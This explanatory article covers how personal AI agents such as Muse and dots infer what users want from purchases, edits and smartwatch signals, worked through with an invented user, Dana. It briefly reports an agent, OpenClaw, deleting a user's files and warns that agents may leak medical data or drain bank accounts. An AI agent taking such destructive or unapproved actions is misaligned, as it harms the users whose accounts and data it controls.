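# How personal AI agents infer what their users want from behaviour and bodily signals, and where they go wrong

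## What is a personal agent, and what does it have to learn?

A personal agent is an AI system that uses one person's data and accounts to act on that person's behalf. It may read a calendar, inbox, bank account or smartwatch measurements, then book a trip, answer a message or make a purchase. Meta and OpenAI launched consumer agents of this kind in September 2026, but research on software that learns its user's habits goes back to the early 1990s.

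A personal agent needs to estimate what its user wants. Users tell it some of what they want, and it has to infer the rest from evidence. Researchers call this value learning. It lets the agent act without a full specification.

Dana, an invented user, has given an agent access to her calendar, bank account and smartwatch. On most working nights she orders a late takeaway, which might mean that she enjoys the food or only that she gets home too tired to cook. On Thursdays she sings in a choir, and her watch reports high stress. She may dread choir practice, or it may be the most exciting evening of her week. When she travels she asks for the cheapest fare, although her balance is large. She could be saving for something, or she could dislike paying more than she has to.

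### Signals, preferences and goals

Dana's takeaway orders are a behavioural signal, which is a record of what a user does. So are purchases, calendar entries, clicks, edits and mouse movements. The stress reading comes from a physiological signal, which is a measurement of the user's body, such as heart rate, sleep, skin conductance, gaze or brain activity. The agent stores facts, inferences and past events about the user in a user profile. OpenAI, for example, describes a background process called "dreaming" that draws on many past conversations to build ChatGPT's memory of a user. The company adopted it partly because memories saved one at a time go out of date.

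Writers on the subject distinguish several meanings of "what Dana wants". Her stated preference is what she says she wants, such as the cheapest fare. Her revealed preference is what her choices suggest she wants, which on most working nights is takeaway. Her reflective preference is what she would endorse after thinking it over. She might decide she would rather cook twice a week, or that a job she likes is worth the takeaways.

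An intention is what the user has asked for, or would approve if they understood what the agent was about to do. When Dana asks for the cheapest Thursday fare, she probably does not intend to miss choir for it, though she has not said so. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Avatar Intelligence*, in which a work trip clashes with a parent–teacher meeting that the user promised weeks earlier to attend. They suggest that the agent look for a later departure before changing the calendar, and ask the user what to do if neither commitment can move.

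To choose between actions, an agent needs some way to compare their results. Theorists often describe this as a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that the agent tries to make as high as possible. (When the function scores single steps, they call it a reward function.) Suppose Dana can take a journey that costs 30 and lasts five hours, or one that costs 55 and lasts two. A very simple utility function would be

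U = −price − w × hours

where w is the amount she would pay to save an hour. The slow journey scores −30 − 5w and the fast one −55 − 2w, so the fast one wins whenever w is above about 8.3. Her request for the cheapest fare points to a low w. Her bank balance might push the agent's estimate up, if other people with that much money usually pay to save time. The sum itself is easy, and the hard part of value learning is to find w, along with everything that this function leaves out.

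*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea more generally by treating the agent as a policy, π(a | s, h, p), which gives the probability of each action a. Here s is the state of the world (the fares on sale today), h is the agent's internal state, including what it has retrieved from memory, and p is its representation of the user's preferences. An agent without personalisation has no p. Adding p means that the same request can lead to different results for different users, and that any error in p affects the action.

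### What the agents on sale in late 2026 can read and do

Meta began releasing Muse in the United States in September. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for its user, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It pays with a single-use card number through Stripe's Link service. It can connect to email, calendar, payment, health, shopping and smart home apps, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent*. Users choose which to connect. Muse also makes suggestions unprompted and can act on a detail the user mentioned only once. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, Lance Ulanoff describes letting it look through his inbox. Muse found an important message he had missed and drafted a reply, which he and Muse edited before it was sent.

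OpenAI's agents, called dots, followed on 29 September. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot runs on its own cloud computer with a browser, and that plugins link it to over 4,000 apps. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the company promises that dots learn what matters to a user and help "before you ask". In one example, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Subscribers in the US can also approve purchases through a ChatGPT Wallet, according to Keverenge's later article, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. Wu and colleagues describe two similar products, Grok Bot and Cue, and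 observe that users of all these agents still set the goals and decide when consequential actions may go ahead.

ChatGPT can read bank and health data. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) says that US subscribers can let it see their balances, transactions, investments and debts, though it cannot change anything in the accounts. In the company's sample conversation, a user asks for help saving a little more. ChatGPT finds about $1,620 of spending on dining and drinks over some fourteen weeks, calls dining one of the easiest places for spending to "drift", and proposes a cap of $450 a month. The user was spending about $500 a month, so the cap would save about $50, but the reply estimates $150 to $250. The word "drift" is an inference, because a list of payments cannot show whether the user regrets the meals. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes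 access to medical records and to Apple Health, including sleep, activity and data from wearables. By default, ChatGPT asks before it uses them. Some manufacturers' own scores may not transfer, so ChatGPT might not receive a stress score like Dana's even when it receives other data from the watch.

### Two early systems

The Calendar Apprentice, which Tom Mitchell and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described in 1994, learned a user's scheduling habits from their calendar. As the user entered a meeting, the program suggested details such as its length, place and time. The user accepted or replaced each suggestion, and either response gave the program another example to learn from. For the length of a meeting, accurately predicting what someone usually does is close to knowing what they want. The same method would quickly learn Dana's takeaway habit and could fill in tonight's order,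 but it would not learn whether she would like to break the habit.

Microsoft Research started the Lumière project in 1993 to help people with office software. Its aim was to infer what a user was trying to do, which is a harder task than predicting the next entry in a calendar. Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (2013), in *The Lumière Project*, a paper they first presented in 1998, explain that they used Bayesian reasoning, in which a system starts with a probability for each possible goal and revises it as evidence comes in:

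P(goal | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | goal) × P(goal)

A goal therefore becomes more probable when the user's actions are more likely under that goal than under the others. The evidence included searches through several menus, commands that the user undid at once, and sudden pauses. A pause is a weak clue because people tend to pause when they would welcome help, but also when something else has distracted them, and the model allowed for both. It also gave older actions less weight, in some cases halving their weight after each set number of further actions. The design called for the assistance with the highest expected utility for the user, given these probabilities and the disruption of interrupting them. Microsoft shipped a descendant of the system in January 1997 as the Office Assistant in Office '97.

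Before building the models, the team tested how well people could recognise a user's goals. Experts sat in a separate room, watched the user's screen during spreadsheet tasks, and typed advice that appeared to come from an experimental help system. They could recognise goals but were usually unsure of them. When they guessed wrong, users took the bad advice seriously and began to try the features it mentioned. The experts then took this as a sign that they had guessed correctly, and gave more of the same advice. With practice they became more cautious and began to phrase advice conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then..."). Better software will not remove all of this difficulty, because some of it lies in the evidence, including user reactions that make a wrong guess look right.

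### Why infer at all?

Users could instead write down what they want, but Dana could not finish such a list for her fare and would not want to. It would need rules for changes of train, early starts, luggage, refunds, choir nights and the price at which she would stay at home. Wu and colleagues point out that users of agents already do much of this work, because they have to resolve unclear goals and check the results. Xu and colleagues add that explicit preferences are highly informative but sparse, which is why developers fall back on behaviour.

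The same argument appears in work on much more powerful systems. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, argues that human values seem too complex to program explicitly, so the best hope may be a machine that learns them. Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, adds that even small errors in a written specification can lead to bad results, whereas machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis in a very large space. A commenter objected that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to specify how the machine should interpret the data, and can get that wrong too. Shah largely accepted the point. An agent that infers what Dana wants saves her from writing the list, but it relies on assumptions about her that she never sees.

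Mistakes in those assumptions matter more when the system acts. If a recommender misjudges Dana, she scrolls past a restaurant she doesn't want, but an agent with access to her bank account may already have spent her money. In Fast Company Middle East, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that agents could "damage someone's reputation, leak sensitive medical information, or even deplete bank accounts". Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email and said that it deleted files from her Mac.

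The main products have approval prompts, which reduce this risk but do not cover every action. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* notes that Muse completes some "low-risk" tasks without sign-off, and quotes Meta's statement that the agent "can and will still make mistakes". What counts as low-risk also depends on the user. Moving an appointment spends no money, but Dana may mind it more than a small purchase if the new time is a Thursday evening.

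### Narrow and ambitious value learning

How much an agent has to learn depends on what it is for. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on the reference site Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two ends of a spectrum. At the narrow end, the agent learns the goals a person is pursuing at the moment, for example that they want an appointment on Tuesday and do not want to inconvenience anyone. It may correct only errors that the person would recognise as errors. At the ambitious end, the agent learns what the person wants in the very long run, well enough to keep pursuing it if they died tomorrow, and its plans may be quite different from theirs.

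Shah's version of the ambitious project is to learn an explicit utility function from human behaviour, good enough that an AI system could maximise it and do better for people than they could do for themselves. This is a far higher standard than any single task sets, as the fare formula shows. With w = 2, the formula ranks the journey for 30 above the one for 55, as Dana asked. But if the agent can search every possible route, the same formula ranks a fifteen-hour journey for 5 higher still, because it scores −35 and the journey for 30 scores −40. Dana would probably object. The formula was adequate for choosing between two ordinary journeys, but nobody had tested it on anything else.

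Christiano thinks the ambitious version may have no clear answer, since people are often uncertain about what they want and give inconsistent replies to simple questions. He also sees a limit to the narrow version, because a clever enough machine will eventually make plans that no person would have thought of, and users will want to benefit from them. He still expects narrow learning to go further than it first appears. An agent could learn that its user wants to stay in effective control of it, and could keep asking questions as circumstances change.

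Shah discusses ambitious value learning under deliberately unrealistic assumptions: unlimited computing power and data, including records of how a person would behave in any simulated situation. These assumptions set aside two practical problems that Dana's agent has from its first day. It may act before its estimate of Dana's values has settled, and it may meet situations in which that estimate no longer holds.

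The products of 2026 mostly do narrow work, handling one booking or refund at a time. Their makers promise more. An agent that managed Dana's food, money and evenings without being asked would need much more than a list of her current errands. It still wouldn't need a utility function good enough to maximise without limit, as long as it kept to familiar choices and she could overrule it.

### Where the estimate and the user can diverge

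Errors can enter at four points between what happens in Dana's life and what the agent does. One is when the agent interprets the signal. The watch's high stress score on Thursdays may reflect the effort or the pleasure of singing, and an agent that reads it as distress has made a mistake before reasoning about her preferences.

The agent also has to infer preferences from behaviour. A bank record may accurately show that Dana bought a takeaway at ten at night, but to conclude that she prefers takeaway, the agent needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's preferences produce their choices. If it assumes that people choose what they like best, it will miss the possibility that she was too tired to do anything else. This problem affects every method that infers goals from behaviour, including the best-known one, inverse reinforcement learning.

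The agent also has to choose which preference counts. Suppose it knew for certain that Dana asks for the cheapest fare, that she arrives in a worse mood after slow journeys, and that on reflection she would pay a little more for a faster one. It would still have to decide whether to follow her words or her considered view. More data about Dana would not settle that, because it is a question about what the agent owes her.

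The last is acting on the estimate. An agent might correctly estimate a 70 per cent chance that Dana would like to skip choir this week. It could suggest this to her, and she could say no in a few seconds. But if it told the choir she wasn't coming, there would be a 30 per cent chance that she would lose an evening she wanted.

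## How does an agent turn behaviour into an estimate of preferences?

Suppose Dana's bank record shows a takeaway on three of the last four working nights. An agent can infer what she prefers by reasoning backwards, as Lumière did, estimating how likely that pattern would be under each preference she might have. Agents built on language models mostly use a looser method. They write sentences about the user, attach a confidence level to each, and look them up when they need to act.

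### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the system searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave three algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed the behaviour was optimal and began by describing every reward function that would make it so.

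An agent can't expect Dana to always do what suits her best. If she did, and the four nights were alike, the three takeaway nights would show that takeaway is at least as good for her as cooking, and the other night would show that cooking is at least as good as takeaway. Both can be true only if she is indifferent, so one night of cooking would cancel the evidence from the other three. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) combines prior knowledge with evidence from a person's actions to give each possible reward function a probability. A function that fits one night badly then loses some probability but isn't ruled out.

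The calculation starts with a set of candidate reward functions. In this example, Dana's agent has just two, one in which takeaway is worth 1 more to her than cooking and one in which it is worth 1 less. Before looking at the bank record, the agent assigns each a prior probability of 0.5.

Next it needs a behavioural model, to connect what she wants with what she does. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality:

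P(choice) = exp(β × U(choice)) / Σ exp(β × U(option))

where U is the utility of an option to Dana and the sum runs over all the options she had. The number β (beta) sets how reliably she picks the better one. At zero she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula from the idea of a person who settles for something good enough. If all the agent assumes is that her choices fall short of the best by a certain amount on average, this is the least committal model it can use. The larger the shortfall, the lower the β.

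With β at 1, Dana picks the option she prefers with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. The agent can now work out the likelihood of her four nights under each candidate:

- If she prefers takeaway: 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.27 ≈ 0.105
- If she prefers cooking: 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.73 ≈ 0.014

The first number is e², or about 7.4, times the second, because each takeaway multiplies the odds by e and the night she cooks divides them by e. Since the priors were equal, the posterior probability that she prefers takeaway is 7.4/8.4, or 0.88.

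But she may get home so tired that she chooses almost at random. With β at 0.2, she picks the option she prefers only 55 per cent of the time, so the odds that she prefers takeaway fall to e^0.4, or about 1.5, and the posterior is 0.60. The agent's average estimate of how much more she values takeaway than cooking falls from 0.76 to 0.20. The bank record is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the agent's assumption about how closely her choices follow her preferences.

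With more data, the posterior could recover even at β = 0.2, reaching 0.88 after fifteen takeaways in twenty nights. But the formula treats tiredness as noise that pushes her towards cooking as often as towards takeaway. Real tiredness probably pushes her towards takeaway. If so, each extra week of data makes the agent more confident in a conclusion that may be false.

The agent can also estimate β from Dana's choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models, estimating their preferences and decision errors together and then averaging over the errors. If the agent starts out thinking that Dana's β is equally likely to be 1 or 0.2, its posterior for "prefers takeaway" is 0.74. The probability that β is 1 only falls from 0.50 to 0.49, because four nights contain almost no information about how carefully she chooses.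 The paper also points out that preferences and decision errors can trade off in explaining the same choices. In this formula, a person who cares a lot but chooses carelessly looks just like one who chooses carefully but hardly cares.

Dinner on a single night is about the simplest case. Inverse reinforcement learning usually deals with sequences of actions, because people do some things only for the sake of others. Dana might shop on Sunday so that she can cook on Tuesday. The agent then has to work out how someone with each candidate reward function would plan. This often takes too much computation, and Jeon and colleagues note that researchers either approximate the posterior or keep only the reward function that fits best. An agent that kept only the best fit would record that Dana prefers takeaway, whether the probability was 0.88 or 0.60.

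*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that inference that assumes optimal behaviour is not robust to any kind of misspecification, while inference using the Boltzmann model is robust to several kinds. The paper still warns that a wrong behavioural model can make the results badly wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes all the standard models as misspecified, because people are much more complicated than any of them.

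### Corrections, silence and stop commands

Besides Dana's purchases, her agent sees her edit its drafts, cancel things, give instructions and ignore notifications. Jeon and colleagues propose treating all of these as choices. To interpret one, the agent needs to know what options she had, which they call the choice set, and what each would have led to. Then it can apply the Boltzmann formula as before. They call this reward-rational implicit choice, "implicit" because nobody shows the person a list of options.

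| What Dana does | What she could have done | What the agent can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two fares | Pick the other | She prefers the journey she picked |
| Moves a delivery from seven to eight | Move it to any other time | Eight suits her better than the other times |
| Stops a booking halfway | Let it finish | She prefers no booking to that one |
| Sees a proposed booking and does nothing | Stop it | She prefers that booking to none |
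| Says "no trips on Thursday evenings" | Give a different instruction | She prefers the trips this allows to those other instructions would allow |

Stopping a booking has no value of its own to Dana, so the agent compares the outcomes of stopping and not stopping. If she stops, she keeps only what has already happened, and if she does nothing, she gets the finished booking. The agent can treat her tap on the button as evidence that she prefers the first outcome to the second, and use that evidence next month as well as tonight. But the agent still doesn't know why she stopped the booking. It could be the price, the time or the choir practice she would have missed.

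To interpret an instruction, an agent needs to consider what else the user could have said. "No trips on Thursday evenings" suggests that Dana still wants trips at other times, even though it is literally consistent with never booking one again, because the choice set also includes a sentence ruling out all trips. Jeon and colleagues show that their formula produces this reasoning without a separate rule. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) applies a similar method to flights. After each request, the agent updates a posterior over how much the user cares about price, airline and so on, to help it choose well among flights the user has never mentioned.

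The same approach suggests a better way to interpret Dana's rule, "the cheapest fare". Designers often write a reward function that works in the situations they have in mind and fails in others, so Jeon and colleagues treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. Dana's rule probably works for the fares she usually sees. An agent that treated the rule as evidence of what she wants would be less sure that she'd accept a fifteen-hour journey to save 25, because she probably didn't have such a journey in mind.

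Ratings can mislead too. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a system based on how well it did compared with what they expected. A thumbs-down from Dana may mean only that a good restaurant was worse than expected that night.

To combine signals, the agent multiplies their likelihoods, and each kind of signal can have its own β. Dana's choices on late, tired evenings might get a β of 0.2. Suppose that on a quiet Sunday she also deliberately edits the agent's meal plan, changing a takeaway to a home-cooked dinner, and the agent gives this edit a β of 1. The three takeaways and one night of cooking multiply the odds that she prefers takeaway by e^0.4, and the edit divides them by e, so the probability falls from 0.60 to 0.35. This calculation assumes that the signals are independent given her preferences. If a single deadline kept her late all week and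 led to all three takeaways, the agent would be counting one cause three times.

The kind of response a user chooses can also be informative. If Dana stops a booking when she could have edited it, perhaps no small change would have made it acceptable. Jeon and colleagues call the choice between kinds of response a meta-choice and model it with the same formula.

### When the agent is wrong about the options

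All of this depends on the choice set, the options the user had, which the agent usually has to guess. Silence is the clearest example. If a notification arrives while Dana's phone is in her bag at choir, she can't stop the booking. An agent that thinks she can will take her silence as approval.

Or suppose that Dana books one journey herself and pays 30. Another company was selling the same journey for 24, but its fare was further down the page and she never saw it. Her agent, which can read the whole page, considers two explanations. Either she cares only about price, or she would pay 10 extra to travel with the company she chose. With equal priors, and β at 0.2 per unit of money, the probabilities of her choice are:

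- If she cares only about price: 1 / (1 + e^1.2) ≈ 0.23
- If she would pay 10 extra for the company: 1 / (1 + e^−0.8) ≈ 0.69

The agent estimates a probability of 0.75 that she is loyal to the company. Its arithmetic is correct, but its calculation left out the fact that she saw only one fare. With that fact included, the probability would have stayed at 0.50, because both explanations predict that she buys the only ticket she can see. Next time, the agent may pay extra on her behalf to book with the company, even though she isn't loyal to it.

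Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) give an almost identical example in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. A shopper notices only the more expensive of two packets of peanuts, and a robot infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging. To see how much such errors matter, the researchers simulated people demonstrating routes across a grid with patches of lava. A simulated robot inferred what the person wanted, once with the right choice set and once with a wrong one. The researchers sorted the errors into five classes, according to how the two sets overlapped and whether the person had access to the best route.

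The median loss was zero in every class, because the robot's beliefs often changed too little to alter its route. But one class had a far higher mean loss than the others, at 2.06, compared with 0.23 and about zero for the two most similar classes. In this class, the robot's assumed set of routes included the best route, which the person couldn't take, and left out some routes the person could take. The person's choice could then be the worst route in the robot's assumed set. In one case, the person picked the less bad of two poor routes, and the robot inferred that they wanted a long route through as much lava as possible.

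Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, which makes this worst case less likely. That advice would not help with Dana's ticket, because the agent wrongly included a fare she never saw. It would do better to record what was on her screen, or to ask whether she had noticed the cheaper fare. The opposite mistake, leaving out an option she did have, is easier to catch because the agent can detect it as soon as she chooses that option.

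### Writing the user down in sentences

Nobody has written a list of candidate utility functions for the whole of Dana's life, and an agent that reads her email and calendar would need one. Language models offer a way round this, because they can propose explanations that no programmer listed in advance. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, describe a system that does so. (Horvitz also worked on Lumière, where the team had to specify the possible goals by hand.)

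A General User Model, or GUM, is a collection of plain-language statements about one person, called propositions. The system can take in screenshots, notifications, emails or anything else its language model can read. For each new observation, the model first writes an explanation of what the user seems to be doing, then a proposition, then a confidence score from 1 to 10. It also estimates how quickly the proposition will go out of date, since "is a PhD student" stays true for longer than "is debugging a memory leak".

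The system then searches for older propositions on the same subject and prompts the language model to revise them using the new one. In an example from the paper, the system has recorded with confidence 6 that the user looks at ice cream recipes while writing. It then records, also with confidence 6, that the user sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The revised proposition is that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user, with confidence 10. The language model generated that 10 as text, as it did the proposition, without using a β or calculating how likely the two events would be if the proposition were false.

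When an assistant needs to act, it retrieves the propositions that bear on the task. An assistant built by the same team combined the propositions that the user was probably going to a friend's wedding in Chicago (0.8), owned no suitable formal clothes (0.6) and needed to budget (0.5), then suggested looking for cheap suit hire. If the three propositions were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be only 0.24. The language model receives the scores when it writes a suggestion and gives the suggestion a score of its own, but nothing requires it to multiply the propositions' scores together.

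Shaikh and colleagues tested the propositions on 18 people, each of whom ran 200 of their own emails through the system. The participants judged 76 per cent of the full system's propositions accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence. Versions without some of the components were about as accurate, so retrieving and revising mainly improved the confidence scores. The team measured these with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the truth (1 for an accurate proposition, 0 for an inaccurate one). A lower score is better. The full system scored 0.17, against 0.36 for a version that revised propositions without the retrieval step.

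That is a clear improvement, but 0.17 is only slightly better than the score of about 0.18 that a system would get by giving every proposition 76 per cent confidence. In a second trial, five people let the system watch their screens for five days. They judged 79 per cent of the propositions accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.17 that a constant confidence of 79 per cent would have scored. Most of the error came from underconfidence, which is safer than overconfidence in an agent that spends money. Still, the confidence scores did not separate true propositions from false ones well enough for an agent to rely on them heavily.

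One participant in the email study sometimes ordered food through delivery services, and the system concluded that this person valued convenience and was willing to pay for it. It could easily write the same of Dana, and she might agree. But inferring what a person values from what they buy took much care in the Boltzmann calculation, and here a language model does it in one sentence. If Dana orders because she is exhausted, "values convenience" is at best a partial explanation.

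Another participant found a proposition, held with fairly high confidence, that described an interest they didn't have. It came from a phishing email that somebody else had put in their inbox. A system that summarises everything on the screen can infer preferences without considering what the user did and what else they could have done, which a method based on choices would at least have to take into account.

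### From habits to motives

In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that systems like GUM learn what people do but not why. Their method looks for motives by connecting observations that seem unrelated. The first layer consists of observations from the user's screen. To build the second, a language model groups each day's observations and writes an "insight" about each group. To build the third, it groups insights from different days and writes a new insight about each group. An observation can belong to several groups or to none. The method keeps the links between layers, so a reader can trace a conclusion back to the observations that support it.

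For Dana, such a system might connect the late takeaways with meetings that overran and recipes she had saved but never cooked. It might then write that she would like to cook but work leaves her too tired. This is a bigger guess than "orders takeaway", but it is much more useful because it suggests a different kind of help, such as keeping one early evening a week free.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method with nine people, who recorded their screens for at least four days and then rated statements about themselves, half from behaviour latticing and half from a GUM. They gave 174 ratings on a scale from −3 to 3. The behaviour latticing statements scored higher for depth, meaning that they revealed something important about the person, with an average of 1.17 compared with −0.37 for the GUM statements. The GUM statements scored higher for accuracy, with an average of 1.72 compared with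 1.30.

The difference in depth is large. The paper also concludes that the insights do not sacrifice accuracy, because the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). With nine participants, that is weak evidence that the two are equally accurate, and the simplest reading is that deeper statements were wrong somewhat more often. Participants may also have agreed with some insights because they would fit many people. One insight, for example, described a participant as pursuing many commitments without a single clear focus, which is true of a lot of busy people. Asking participants to also rate insights about somebody else would have shown how much of the agreement came from such general statements.

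A separate group of 12 people then let an agent called Dawn observe their computer use for at least four days. Dawn drew insights from the first three days and used them to propose actions for tasks on the last day. The participants rated 140 proposed actions, half from Dawn and half from an agent that had only the facts relevant to the task. On a scale from 1 to 7, Dawn's proposals scored 4.60 for addressing the person's underlying needs, against 3.84 for the other agent's. Both scored 4.87 for usefulness to the task at hand. So guessing at motives did help, at least by the participants' own ratings, which they gave before they had lived with the results.

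The failures came from inferring too much from limited evidence. One student said that the insights about her were skewed because the system had watched her only during spring break. The system told another participant that the time he spent cooking with friends was in tension with his research. He agreed about the tension but not that it was a problem, and wondered for a moment whether his life was in disarray. The method encourages this kind of inference because its instructions ask the language model to group observations that conflict. A system looking for tensions could decide that Dana's Thursday choir practice conflicts with her unfinished work, and treat the best evening of her week as a problem.

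### What becomes of uncertainty

In the Boltzmann calculation, the agent keeps a probability for each candidate and updates it by a definite amount when new evidence arrives, and anyone who knows β can check the result. However, these probabilities cover only the candidates on the list. Dana's agent assigned an 88 per cent probability to her preferring takeaway to cooking, but it could not consider that she might prefer to leave work at six, because that was not on its list.

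A language model can produce that explanation, but the uncertainty is harder to track. A GUM gives each proposition a confidence score but has no rule for combining the scores. Behaviour latticing doesn't estimate uncertainty at all, so the agent receives an insight based on three days of behaviour in the same confident prose as one based on three months. Zhao and colleagues suggest that adding such estimates might reduce the method's tendency to overinterpret.

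The agent's actions may not reveal the problem, because different beliefs can lead to the same action. An agent that must choose Dana's dinner will order takeaway whether it puts the probability that she prefers it at 0.60 or 0.88. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares language models with an ideal Bayesian assistant that recommends flights, and separately examines the flight each one recommends, the probabilities it gives to the three flights on offer, and its beliefs about the user.

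Some researchers are trying to combine the two approaches. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a language model to list several goals that a person might have and to give each a probability q. The training reward is

Σ q × [log P(actions | goal) + log P(goal)] − Σ q × log q

The first sum is high when the model puts its probability on plausible goals that explain what the person did. The second part is high when the model spreads its probability over several goals, which discourages it from settling on one too soon. The Bayesian posterior is the best possible answer for a given list of goals. For Dana's two candidates, with β at 1, that would be 0.88 and 0.12.

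In a simulated household, a helper that used these estimates sped up a person's chores by 19.1 per cent. The gain fell to 10.3 per cent when the model gave only its single best guess, and to 5.2 per cent without the term that rewards spreading. In a trial with 12 real people controlling the main character, the gain was 19.7 per cent. Keeping track of uncertainty made the helper more useful, but its task was only to work out which objects someone wanted on a table, which is much narrower than working out what they value. The method also still relies on a behavioural model. In the household experiments, this is another language model, which supplies the probability of the actions given each goal. Any assumptions it makes about tired people are in its weights, where nobody can read them directly as they could read β.

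### Who can inspect the result

Dana could read a GUM. Shaikh and colleagues' assistant has a page where users can view, edit, add and delete propositions, each linked to the observations behind it. She could find "values convenience", see that it came from her food orders, and correct it. A table of reward weights would be much less useful to her, although a specialist could check it more rigorously than a GUM.

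Readable sentences also have drawbacks. One participant in the GUM trial said she would rather hide the propositions about her abilities, even the true ones. A deleted sentence may come back, since the system could write it again after the next late order. And because a proposition is only an input to the language model, Dana can see that the agent has noted her taste for convenience, but not how much weight the model gives it when picking a restaurant.

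*From Weights to Words* (2026) offers a way to make a mathematical model readable. The user picks between two options, and the system shows in plain language what it would infer from the choice, on a scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". The user can confirm or change each inference before the system uses it. If Dana had seen "you like this train company" after buying her ticket, she could have quickly corrected it, and the agent would not have needed to know which fares she had seen.

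Newer agents learn in ways that may be harder to check. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, an agent that watches a user's desktop and learns when to offer help. Coco stores GUM propositions linked to their evidence. It also learns from the user's reactions, counting engagement with an offer as a success and rejection as a failure. After staying silent, it looks back for signs that the user could have used help, such as repeating the same operation or getting stuck. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that these signs show possible openings for help but do not confirm that the user wanted it.

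In a week-long study with ten people, Coco became much better at judging when to step in. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its offers that were right with the share of good moments it caught, rose from 0.199 to 0.515. One version of its learning step rewrites a list of short instructions, which a user could in principle read, and the other adjusts the model's weights. If Dana used the second version, she could delete every sentence the agent had written about her, but what it had learned from her dismissals would still affect when it interrupted her.

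## What can bodily signals reveal about what a person wants?

Dana's purchases show what she did, but the agent has to guess how she felt about it. Her watch takes measurements all day, including during choir practice and the late takeaway, but it doesn't measure her preferences. The agent has to infer the state of her body from the sensor readings, then what she feels from the state of her body, and then what she wants from what she feels.

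### From the wrist to a preference

A wrist-worn watch shines light into the skin and uses the reflection to detect each pulse of blood. From the gaps between pulses it estimates heart rate and heart rate variability, which is how much the gaps differ from one another. A common measure of variability is

RMSSD = √(average of (gap − previous gap)²)

Suppose four gaps between Dana's heartbeats last 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds. The differences are 50, −60 and 50, so the RMSSD is about 54 milliseconds. If the watch detects the middle beat 100 milliseconds late, the gaps become 800, 950, 690 and 840, and the RMSSD rises to about 194. A longer recording would reduce the effect of one such error, but a watch on a moving wrist can make many.

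*62 Garmin Devices Failed to Track HRV Accurately Against a Clinical ECG* (the5krunner, 2026) describes a study that compared a Garmin device with a full electrocardiogram over a whole day. The device was tolerably accurate while people lay down, sat or slept. Its readings matched the electrocardiogram much less closely when they walked, stood or changed posture, and for some participants the RMSSD, a measure of heart rate variability, was off by more than 100 milliseconds. The errors did not all go in the same direction, so an agent couldn't apply one correction to everybody.

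Even an accurate reading can have many causes. Climbing stairs, coffee, a fever or a deadline can raise heart rate. Singing may also change the gaps between heartbeats, because breathing affects them and singers control their breath over long phrases.

Knowing what someone feels is also not enough to know what they want. Dana may feel sick with nerves before a solo and still want to sing it. Or she may enjoy an evening on the sofa and later wish she had gone out.

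### Arousal and valence

Psychologists often describe a feeling by its arousal, meaning how activated the person is, and its valence, meaning how pleasant it feels. In 1980 the psychologist James Russell arranged emotions in a circle around these two dimensions. Excitement and fear are both high in arousal, but excitement is pleasant and fear isn't. Contentment and gloom differ in the same way, but both are low in arousal.

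Heart rate follows arousal much better than valence. When someone is about to make an effort or face a threat, the sympathetic nervous system speeds up the heart and makes the skin sweat. This prepares the body for action whether the person is looking forward to what comes next or dreading it. The activity of the muscles used to smile and frown follows valence more closely, but a watch can't measure it.

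So a high stress score on Thursdays is good evidence that choir raises Dana's physiological arousal, but poor evidence about whether she enjoys it. Suppose the watch would report high stress on 80 per cent of choir nights whether she loved choir or dreaded it. Then the scores would give the agent no reason to change its estimate of whether she loves it, however many Thursdays it observed.

An agent that took the word "stress" literally could become confident that she dreads choir even if she loves it. If it assumed that a high score was twice as likely when she dreaded choir as when she loved it, each high score would double the odds of dread. If the odds started even, four Thursdays with high scores would raise them to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94.

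### Nearly 800 students and their watches

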